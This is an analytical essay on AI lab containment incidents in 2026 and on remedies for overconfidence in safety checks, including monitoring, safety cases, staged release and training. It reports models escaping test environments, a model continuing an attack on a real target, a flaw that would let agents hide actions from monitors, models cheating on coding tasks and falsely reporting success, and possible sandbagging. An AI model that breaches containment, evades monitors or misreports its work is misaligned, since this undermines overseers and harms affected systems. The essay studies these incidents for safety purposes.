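Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later put this more strongly in a letter to Congress and then walked the letter back. The wrong configuration explains how the models got out, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

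### What trust in the test environment explains

Both companies concluded that the protections on their public products would have stopped or flagged much of this behaviour. OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

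Running the tests without these safeguards looks somewhat like risk compensation. Anthropic writes that testing a model without safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model, so the belief that the environment would contain it made a more dangerous test acceptable. But a developer has to remove some safeguards anyway to measure a model's full ability, so this belief probably did not cause the practice.

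Monitoring is different because a monitor that only reads records does not limit what the model can do. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal its problem sooner. Neither company explained in its account why staff left the monitors off. If they did so because they trusted the isolation, this was complacency, but a decision to save computing power or a simple oversight would explain it equally well.

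OpenAI now requires monitoring in all training and evaluations where a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised wider monitoring and stricter checks on its partners. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training.

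### Policies and pauses

Leading developers publish policies that name dangerous abilities in advance and set out the safeguards a model needs if evaluations show that it has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each developer sets the thresholds, runs the evaluations and decides what the results mean.

A policy that controls only public release would not have prevented either company's incidents, because they happened before release. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies have often not gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how the companies use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

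According to Calvin's list, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, it abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. The company now also sets itself safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal: to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that does at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October, almost three months early. The goal commits the company to useful work but sets no consequence for training if that work fails.

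Yet both companies held back models in the months that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model |
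| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | A decision to raise its standards |
| November | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Concern that safeguards were not keeping pace |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came with a shift of staff and resources towards safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of the five decisions, this one most closely fits the pattern the policies describe, in which a company withholds a model that does badly in an evaluation. Two others followed real failures, and the two in November seem to have been matters of judgement.

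During its August pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and tested them by attacking them, but in September a configuration error still let a model reach the internet. OpenAI paused again, set teams of agents to break out of their environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

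In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that no incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause in general releases on the same day.

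Outsiders cannot easily verify the training delay. The commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and the new date, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had also released new models on 9 November. But it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that something in the schedule changed. The same commentary reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June out of caution and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

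These decisions show that companies that trust evaluations do not always go ahead, but not whether evaluations make companies more cautious overall. Suppose a company evaluates ten models, releases eight and withholds two. If it would have released all ten without evaluations, the evaluations prevented two releases. If it would have released only five out of caution, they led to three extra releases. The public record would be the same in both cases. The extra releases might also be reasonable if the evaluations are good enough to tell safe models from dangerous ones.

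Anthropic's delay is also ambiguous in another way. A company that drops a binding commitment and later delays voluntarily may be as careful as before, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause. They have to judge its caution from the company's own decisions and explanations.

### The claim of normalisation of deviance

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting towards failure as Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers came to accept damage that the design did not allow for. It names four mechanisms: commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, each release without a disaster makes the next one look safer, warnings get lost between departments, and outside overseers lose their independence. The paper argues that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still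 drift, because the drift happens within that process.

AI companies compete hard, and they write and enforce most of their own safety rules. Several researchers have left these companies and said publicly that safety standards were slipping. Their testimony deserves attention, but it cannot show how common the problem is, because people who are satisfied with their employer's standards have less reason to resign or speak out.

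The best-documented matching case is a warning from May that OpenAI lost. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Barkett and colleagues cite the breach mainly to show that agents can escape containment, but the lost warning supports their argument better.

But losing a warning is different from accepting one, as NASA did with the damaged seals. Showing that OpenAI accepted its warning would require evidence that staff discussed the message board and decided they could live with it. According to OpenAI, the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders concerned, and the outside investigators did not examine that period. At Anthropic, nobody knew that the machines were connected, so nobody could have come to accept the connection.

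Barkett and colleagues infer that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution, and they call this shift structurally identical to the one at NASA. But three of the four works they cite for it date from 2018 or earlier, years before the decisions in question, and one of those three is a mathematical model of an AI race. Such works can explain why a company might be tempted to take more risk, but they cannot show that it has done so.

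OpenAI's responses in 2026 are also some evidence against the idea that staff were getting used to escapes, which would probably have weakened the response over time. In early July, the company repaired the service and restarted its evaluations within days. In September, after what it described as limited internet access, it paused training of its most capable models. However, it was under far more public scrutiny by September, and two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

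The evidence on oversight is also mixed. OpenAI set the scope of the July inquiry, as a regulated company would like to do. But METR and Redwood had access that outsiders rarely get, and they published weaknesses embarrassing to OpenAI. Outside oversight of AI companies is still weak, but so little existed before that it is hard to say it has eroded.

The prediction that drift will end in disaster rests on analogy. Barkett and colleagues draw it from Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators were used to handling small faults informally. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them well, but acknowledge that the cases cannot show how often drift leads to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in every industry it covered, but those studies applied this concept to high-risk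 industries, so the review was likely to find the pattern in most of them.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also reason from earlier disasters, and warn that organisations may carry out safety checks as rituals, without asking whether they reduce risk. One of their examples is an AI model that selected patients for extra care, using past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. The example shows that careful developers can overlook a serious fault, but not that passing a check made them less careful.

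Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the departures and policy changes could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI companies discuss such dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. To tell drift from learning, they propose comparing successive versions of company policies. Changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive if standards are drifting.

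Anthropic's rewrite could be an early case for this test. Dropping the commitment to stop made the policy more permissive, which fits drift. The company has since changed the policy again, and its August Risk Report lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Researchers would have to establish whether each change made the policy stricter and what led to it. Timing alone will seldom show what led to a change, because new models and new safety findings now appear within weeks of each other. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released a major model in the same month that OpenAI paused training, so a policy change in October could be a response to either. Researchers would do better to judge the direction of each change from the text, without knowing its date, and then look for internal records of why the company made it.

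## Remedies against overconfidence, and how well they are tested

Organisations can train and warn the people who rely on checks, make developers defend their safety arguments to critics, or limit the damage when a check misses something. Psychologists have tested training and warnings in experiments. Most of the other remedies are supported by argument and a few worked cases, although AI companies have adopted some of these remedies.

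### Training on an aid's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels and gas flows. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training it worked perfectly for half of them, but for the others it raised no alarm for two out of ten faults.

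In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid fail. The groups were small (the percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Three faults later, the aid again gave no alarm, and 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked the fault. The warned students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Training lets people experience that first failure in a simulator, where it does no harm.

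The students learned only about the kind of failure they had seen. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, participants who had instead seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent. A course therefore has to include every main way the aid can fail, but its designers can include only the ways they know about. More checking would not have helped everyone either, because about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis.

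Training also takes time and attention. Each student spent two four-hour sessions in the laboratory, including the test. The students who had seen the aid fail then called up about a third more readings per minute while nothing was wrong. In a real control room, that attention would have to come from other work. The test was on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

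Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an aid's failures affect its users more strongly than its successes do, so experiencing a few failures in training may have a large effect. Performance feedback seems to be a poor substitute. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received it immediately, but their trust in an aid did not follow the changes in its reliability. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Bahner's result is compatible with this, since nearly a fifth of the better-trained students still overlooked each silent failure.

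### Planting known faults in routine work

Airports give baggage screeners similar practice while they work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Without it, many screeners would hardly ever see a threat, because real ones are so rare. Many countries require the system, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of the added threats.

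Laboratory searches for rare targets give some reason to expect that showing airport screeners false threats helps, because short periods of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses. But an airport can't make threats frequent all day without holding up the queue. If the system put a false threat in one bag in 100, threats would be as rare as they were when Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of them. There are also too few real threats to measure directly how much the false ones improve detection.

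The system is more clearly useful for measurement. If an airport inserts 400 images and a screener finds 320, the screener's probability of detecting such images under ordinary working conditions is about 80%, give or take four percentage points. Software can also insert images continuously, which is far easier than disguising old mammograms as new cases.

The measurement covers only the items in the image library, and only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that artefacts and unrealistic scenarios could make the system less effective. A screener who learns to recognise the artefacts could score well and still miss real weapons. Similarly, an AI model could behave well only when it recognises a test.

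AI developers could plant staged misbehaviour in the records that their monitors and staff review, to measure how often the monitors raise an alert and how often someone then acts on it. Staff would spend time on false emergencies, and they might mistake a real alert for an exercise.

### Accountability and warnings

Holding people accountable for their decisions is cheaper than either of these remedies, but the results are mixed. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect from making them accountable. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that feeling accountable helps, or only that careful pilots are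 more likely to say they feel accountable.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared accountability with a warning about possible system errors. Participants used an AI system's recommendations to choose between job applicants. Those warned about errors checked the information more thoroughly, while those reminded of their responsibility did not. The warned participants also thought their decisions were better, though their own opinion is weak evidence of this.

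Reminding people that they are responsible may do little if they already know it, as most pilots do. Penalties for missing a fault would hold people more strongly accountable, but would also give them a reason to hide their misses, which others need to know about.

Warnings also have clear limits, and can change what people believe about a check without changing where they look. Students in both Skitka's and Bahner's studies missed many silent failures after being told that the aid could fail.

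It could therefore work better against risk compensation, which depends more on belief. *False Sense of Security* (Sandman, 2018) advises organisations to say what a precaution cannot do when they introduce it. In the model of the overrated check, this means lowering users' belief *d′* to the true detection probability *d*. Users who then adjust their use avoid the extra harm that overrating the check causes.

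The usual objection to admitting a precaution's weaknesses is that people will then not bother with it. Sandman's evidence against this is from informal focus groups that his colleague Jody Lanard and a group of officials ran with staff at a Malaysian hotel. Some groups heard that hand-washing worked marvellously against bird flu, and others heard that it was not very good but was the best precaution available. People who heard the second message had a stronger intention to wash their hands. Sandman admits that this proves little and that he knows of no proper study.

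He also cites a 2017 survey of healthcare workers who had suffered a flu-like illness. Of those vaccinated against flu, 45% had gone to work while ill, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The vaccinated workers may have thought they were less of a danger to others, but they may also have had work that was harder to miss. People who take one precaution against flu generally take more of the others too, which is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

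Stating the limits of a check takes very little effort. An inspector who reports "no cracks found" on a bridge could also state how often inspectors miss short cracks. An owner who reads this has less reason to raise the bridge's weight limit.

### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case can state such limits, but critics think the format encourages engineers to overlook them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar objection to safety cases for AI and would prefer researchers to focus on gathering evidence about the risks.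 The Nimrod's safety case is an example of the problem that concerns them both.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to badly made safety cases. In a good one, engineers begin by identifying hazards and keep collecting evidence about risk from the start of development until the system is retired, so evidence of danger can still change the design. Feakins and colleagues therefore argue that Greenblatt's demand for evidence is part of good practice rather than an alternative to it. They also object to a proposal that reviewers of AI should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They point out that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it.

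This reply shows that engineers can avoid the bias, but not how often they do. A team that starts early still wants its project to succeed and may become more attached to its argument over the years.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors and reviewers search the argument for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might be false. For the Florida footbridge, one step would have been that an independent firm had checked the design, and a defeater would have been that the firm had not analysed the joints. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, explain that the developer must either deal with each defeater or, after assessing the risk, openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The method makes known objections harder to ignore, but an objection that nobody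 thinks of will still be missed, and a biased team may raise only those it can answer.

Some engineers want to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods in 2017. They varied the inventors' examples and showed that each method could give implausible results. They also found that the inventors had usually offered only an example as evidence, not an experiment or a historical study. A number from such a method could make an argument look better tested than it is. The conservative method of Bishop and colleagues avoids some of this danger but still has to start from a justified belief.

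As Buhl and colleagues conceded, there is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. A direct test would compare the accidents of similar systems with and without safety cases, but that is hardly possible when accidents are rare and regulators require safety cases from a whole industry at once. Researchers could more easily copy the bridge experiment by planting known flaws in a set of safety cases, asking some reviewers to list defeaters and others to read as they normally would, and counting the flaws each group finds.

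### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to examine a published safety case for Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and had a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then uses evaluations to argue that Gemini does not have both abilities.

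Six reviewers spent about one day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case, roughly four person-months in all. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument that others could inspect, but found that it left basic terms undefined, including what counted as severe harm and whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind also did not specify what would make the argument expire, although it was working to improve some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking.

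DeepMind had reasoned that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing it. The reviewers challenged this, citing the CrowdStrike outage and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 when faulty software it had installed sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody hid anything in either case. If oversight can let through a disastrous mistake, a model might be able to get a harmful change accepted without being unusually stealthy.

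CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples because Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers also describe a danger that requires neither ability. Staff could come to rely so much on a current model that the company's defences weaken, and a later model could then exploit this.

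For each evaluation result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They left numerical estimates of this support out of their main findings because the estimates would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

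The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in an AI safety case, even with little help from the developer. It is weaker evidence about the model, because some of the missing analysis may exist inside Google. The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. The review is weaker evidence about Assurance 2.0 because Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and no second team reviewed the same document without his method.

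Reviews like this take a lot of work for an industry that replaces its models within months. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests that reviewing such a case should cost at most a tenth of what it cost to write. By that rule, a review of four person-months would suit a safety case that took at least 40 person-months to prepare. Closer contact between a case's reviewers and its writers could save time. Barrett and colleagues say they could have rejected this safety case early and asked for the missing analysis, instead of doing much of it themselves.

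### Declaring assumptions in advance

Many of the gaps the reviewers found were assumptions that DeepMind had not stated. Barnett and Thiergart have proposed that regulators require AI developers to declare and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, a developer would have to explain why it believes that the test tasks represent the real danger and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. If it could not, it would have to stop development.

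The National Research Council made a similar recommendation for all critical software. It said developers should state exactly which properties they claim for the software, how dependable each is, and what they assume about the environment in which it operates. If safety depends on people acting in a certain way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. For Boeing's MCAS, this would have meant estimating how often a crew facing several alarms responds in time.

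Developers can easily declare their assumptions but may be unable to justify them with current methods, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge for many of the assumptions behind AI evaluations. A rule requiring justification would then stop development or, if regulators were unwilling to stop it, become a formality. No regulator has yet tried such a rule on AI, so there is no record to judge it by.

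In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before developers train their most capable models. A safety case made that early could have mattered for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were still being tested. But the developer would be making the case for a model that does not exist yet. It could check its monitoring and the isolation of its computers directly, while its claims about the model's abilities would have to be based on earlier models. It would need to update the safety case as training went on.

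### When AI does the safety research

Developers increasingly use AI systems for safety research and may come to rely on them for much of the evidence in a safety case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone.

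The argument starts from tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a model's behaviour in a situation too dangerous to try. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. These errors could also differ from human ones, which would make them harder for reviewers to spot. Elsewhere in science, later experiments often correct such mistakes, but here the first clear sign of one might be a disaster after the developer has deployed the model.

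Combining the results creates a further problem, because many copies of one AI system are likely to share its errors. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% belief that a new model is safe and receives ten favourable results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the results are independent, the probability that the model is safe rises to 99.9%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth no more than one result, in which case the probability is only 67%. A developer who wrongly treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if every individual study were sound.

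Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that current models already make. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These errors are fairly easy to catch, so they are better evidence that AI research will contain mistakes than that reviewers will overlook them. The claim about reviewers is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues think the two most promising solutions are to train systems on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, and to break hard tasks into parts that people can check, but they regard both as unsolved.

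### Staged release and limits on use

All of these remedies try to make confidence more accurate. Developers can also limit the harm done when confidence is misplaced. In a staged release, for example, a developer gives a product to a small group and watches what happens before deciding whether to continue.

Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. If the first group in a staged release has 3,000 users, there is a 95% chance that the fault will harm at least one of them. If the fault harms one user in a million, the chance is only 0.3%. Staging is therefore likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones, and it also misses harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts.

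Staged release can work well even if it makes developers less careful. Suppose that tests before release catch 80% of faulty updates, and that a company starts sending each update to one in 1,000 of its customers first. The testers relax and catch only 60%, so twice as many faulty updates get out. If staff notice every fault during the first stage, the total damage is still 0.2% of what it was before staging. If they notice only 90% of the faults, it is about 20%. Reducing the damage further then depends mainly on noticing more faults, so staging is worth little without monitoring.

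Staged release takes time, and it works only if the developer can reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. An AI model may also do harm before release, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, so developers also need stages for internal use.

A more lasting precaution is to allow a system to do only what its developer has shown it can do safely. The National Research Council accepts that a high standard of evidence is sometimes too expensive, and says developers should then simplify the system or, in some cases, not build it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. An agent could carry out low-risk actions by itself, but would need a person's approval for riskier ones and independent verification for the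 most dangerous. A separate program would enforce these permissions, so that persuasive output from a model could not override them.

Their paper is a perspective piece without new data. The middle level of the scheme also depends on people who may approve almost anything an agent proposes. Users also tend to go beyond limits on use over time. The National Research Council gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit. Its makers do not regard it as critical to flight, but pilots may come to depend on it. A limit protects people only if someone keeps checking that they use the system within it.

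### The remedies in order of evidence

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence that it works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training on an aid's failures | Controlled experiments that counted overlooked faults | Larger groups, and tests months later |
| 2 | Planting known faults in routine work | Laboratory searches, and direct measurement of detection at work | Proof that people find more real faults |
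| 3 | Staged release and limits on use | Calculation and individual cases | Comparisons of similar products with and without them |
| 4 | Stating a check's limits | Experiments with mixed results | A test of whether people then take fewer risks |
| 5 | Accountability | An experiment that helped, and two that found no significant benefit | An explanation of when it helps |
| 6 | Safety cases, defeaters and outside review | Worked examples | Any measured effect on safety |
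| 7 | Declared assumptions and safety cases before training | Argument | A trial |

Staged release is the hardest remedy to rank, because no experiment in the table supports it but its main benefit hardly needs one. A fault cannot harm customers who have not yet received the product. If a company doubts its own tests, staged release may help it more than the training at the top of the table, which helps only with failures that people already know how to simulate.
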